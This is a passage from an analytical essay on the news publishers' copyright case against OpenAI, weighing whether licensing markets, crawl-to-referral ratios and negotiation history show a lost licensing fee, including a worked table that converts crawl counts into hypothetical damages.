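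He adds in his brief to Stein that a licence bought to avoid litigation doesn't establish a market either. Suppose an AI company thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of winning a copyright case, but would have to pay $200 million if it lost. It might sensibly pay $20 million for a licence, and more if that also saved it legal fees, even though it believes it needs no licence. Someone who saw only the $20 million payment could mistake it for the value of the articles, when the company paid it to avoid the risk of losing in court.

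In 1999, the U.S. Department of Justice, which now supports OpenAI on fair use, warned federal agencies that routinely paying for photocopying that was already fair use might gradually weaken the government's ability to argue that it was fair. If courts treat cautious payments as proof of a market, a company that believes its use is fair has a reason not to pay anyone.

Still, legal risk is part of the reason people buy any copyright licence. A television station pays for a song because it could be sued if it didn't, and the market for songs is still real. But the law on training, unlike the law on songs, isn't settled. PPC Land observes that a ruling for the defendants on both training and grounding would remove the publishers' bargaining position, while a ruling against them would put a floor under prices. Davies and Guaglione suggest that the emails unsealed in September may already have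 strengthened publishers in licensing talks. If prices move with the lawsuit, they partly reflect expectations about its result, so Stein can't use them to decide what the result should be.

Copyright owners in other cases say the market is now established enough to avoid this problem. RIAA's *Amicus Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), which the record industry filed in a suit against Anthropic, argues that a workable market for training on music already exists and that this removes the "danger of circularity". AAP's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which the News/Media Alliance joined in the same case, adds that healthy licensing markets advance the goals of copyright. The Authors Guild (2026) likewise tells Stein that OpenAI deprived book authors of payment from an existing market.

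The existence of a licensing market rebuts the objection that the lost fee is imaginary, but it doesn't distinguish this case from *Bill Graham*, where the publisher had paid for other pictures. OpenAI seems to be saving its fuller reply. In a footnote to its brief against the authors, it says it expects them to raise its commercial partnerships and will address the argument "in due course".

Some of OpenAI's arguments about the authors would be harder to make about the Times. OpenAI cites cases in which the owner had never licensed the work for the use in question, or in which nobody had ever offered to buy. The Times has sold Amazon a licence that includes training.

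### Licensing at internet scale

Sag also objects that no licensing market could supply enough text to train a modern language model. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, and he estimates that the Times would need about 316,000 years to write that much. His estimate implies the Times produces about 47 million tokens a year, which looks low for a company that says it publishes half a million works annually. But even at ten times that rate, the Times would need more than 30,000 years.

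A model trains on so much text that any one work adds almost nothing to it, so negotiating for that work costs more than the work is worth. OpenAI makes the same point about books. Sag concludes that deals are worthwhile only with companies that have clear rights to large collections, and that these companies together don't have enough text.

The usual remedy for high negotiating costs is an organisation that licenses works on behalf of many copyright owners, as the Copyright Clearance Center did in *Texaco* and ASCAP does for songwriters. Sag thinks this would fail because nobody can reliably trace which works influenced a model's answer, so nobody can tie payment to use. The organisation's fees would work more like a tax, and most of the money would go to the large owners who already have deals.

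The tracing problem may be less serious than he suggests. The Copyright Clearance Center could charge for copies without knowing which article had led a Texaco chemist to a discovery, and an AI licensing body could do the same. The bigger problem is that the payments would be small. Suppose AI companies put $1 billion into a fund for a 15-trillion-token model and shared it equally by token. An 800-token article would earn about five cents. At that rate, the 6.3 million works that the news plaintiffs' experts say are in OpenAI's training data would earn about $340,000 in total, split among five news organisations.

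That is far less than Amazon reportedly pays the Times alone. Either buyers value news much more than average web text, or most of Amazon's money is for something besides training. The unsealed emails give some support to the first explanation. In them, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called its models "excellent at news", which suggests that the company cared about the subject. But the defendants' experts say that the models didn't need news articles to generalise.

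The scale objection is also weakest against these plaintiffs. The test in *Texaco* concerns the market for the plaintiffs' works, not whether a company could license the whole internet. The Times and Ziff Davis are the kind of large owners with which Sag says a deal is possible. If OpenAI could have licensed six million articles from the Times in one contract, the cost of finding a million bloggers does not excuse its failure to do so. The objection is stronger as an argument about what would happen if the rule applied to everyone, since a court that required licences from newspapers would have trouble explaining why it did not require them from bloggers.

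Other filings dispute the claim that licensing is impossible. According to Hendrix, a brief from the Human Consent Foundation and Creative Artists Agency, joined by the actor Cate Blanchett, argues that AI training licences are workable, though it formally takes no side. Chhabria rejected the licensing theory in *Kadrey*, but he was also unconvinced by warnings that copyright would stop the technology. He thought companies expecting to earn billions would find a way to pay if they had to.

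Sag doesn't claim that impossibility decides the fair use question. He also finds the case for licensing live retrieval plausible when a chatbot quotes or closely paraphrases the page it has just fetched. The deals are consistent with this, since Microsoft's marketplace and much of what Amazon bought concern answers to users.

The publishers' claim to a lost fee is stronger for live retrieval than for training. But about 86 per cent of OpenAI's crawls came from its training bot, according to an estimate from Cloudflare's July 2025 data. Most of the 1,500 crawls in the crawl-to-referral ratio were therefore for training, where the right to a fee is most doubtful.

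### What the ratio adds

The ratio can be used to calculate a price per page if visitors count as payment. Suppose a visit is worth five cents to a publisher in advertising. At Prince's figure of two crawls per visitor, Google in 2015 paid the equivalent of 2.5 cents a page. OpenAI paid about a three-hundredth of a cent at 1,500 crawls per visitor, or about a thirtieth of a cent at Cloudflare's ratio of 152 for news sites.

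This is probably the best use the publishers can make of the ratio in a licensing argument. But a low payment doesn't show that they lost a sale. For that, they need evidence of a price OpenAI would have accepted, and the ratio contains no prices.

The ratio doesn't show a willing buyer either. Most of the requests cost OpenAI nothing beyond running its bots, so their number doesn't necessarily show how many OpenAI would have paid for. Prince himself wrote in Cloudflare's July 2025 announcement that "Traffic was always a poor proxy for value". He proposed paying publishers according to how much an article adds to the information AI systems already have. By that measure, one crawl of an exclusive investigation could be worth more than 100,000 crawls of old sports results.

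### From a crawl count to a lost fee

Take again the news site with 150,000 OpenAI crawls and 100 referrals in a month, a ratio of 1,500. Suppose it sets a price of one cent per crawl. The simplest calculation multiplies the two and gives a loss of $1,500 a month. Each row below adds a fact that the ratio leaves out, with invented shares except where Cloudflare's data suggest one:

| What remains | Crawls | At one cent each |
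|---|---|---|
| All requests | 150,000 | $1,500 |
| Requests the site answered with the article (two-thirds) | 100,000 | $1,000 |
| Pages that were new or had changed (half) | 50,000 | $500 |
| Pages OpenAI would still want at one cent (40 per cent) | 20,000 | $200 |
| Pages for search or users' questions, if training is fair use (14 per cent) | 2,800 | $28 |

The figure of one half for unchanged pages is close to what Cloudflare reported for the bots it considers legitimate, and the 14 per cent comes from its July 2025 data on OpenAI's bots. The 40 per cent is a guess, and it matters most because it depends on whether OpenAI would be a willing buyer. If OpenAI would rather skip the site than pay, the last two rows fall to zero. It might skip the site if it could get the same facts from a competitor for free.

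The loss could also be larger than $1,500. OpenAI might have agreed to pay two cents per crawl instead of one. It might also have wanted the archive, which it got from Common Crawl without sending a bot to the site. And the crawl may be the wrong unit to charge for in live retrieval. If OpenAI crawled a popular article once, kept a copy and used it in 5,000 answers, a fee of a tenth of a cent per answer would bring in $5, while a fee per crawl would bring in one cent.

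A site that charges per crawl would charge the same whether it received 100 referrals or 10,000, unless it agreed to a discount in return for visitors. So the publishers would do better to give Stein the number of crawls on each plaintiff's site, by bot and by article, than to give him the ratio. They would also have to limit the count to articles they have asserted in the case.

The publishers may never need to calculate the licensing fees they lost to collect damages. According to PPC Land, they are asking for statutory damages, which a court sets within a range fixed by law, and want Judge Stein to count them per article rather than per newspaper issue. The licensing market matters mainly to whether the copying was fair use.

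The history of negotiations is better evidence of harm to a licensing market than the number of crawls. OpenAI says it was in "good-faith discussions" with the Times in 2023. A draft contract or an offer from those talks could show that OpenAI was willing to pay, and how much, though the two sides might disagree about whether the money was for training, for showing articles in ChatGPT or for avoiding a lawsuit.

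Amazon reportedly pays the Times $20 million a year, which suggests that a license could cost far more than a per-crawl fee would. At one cent per crawl, a bot that fetched each of the six million Times articles in the case once would owe about $60,000. It would have to make two billion requests a year to owe $20 million.
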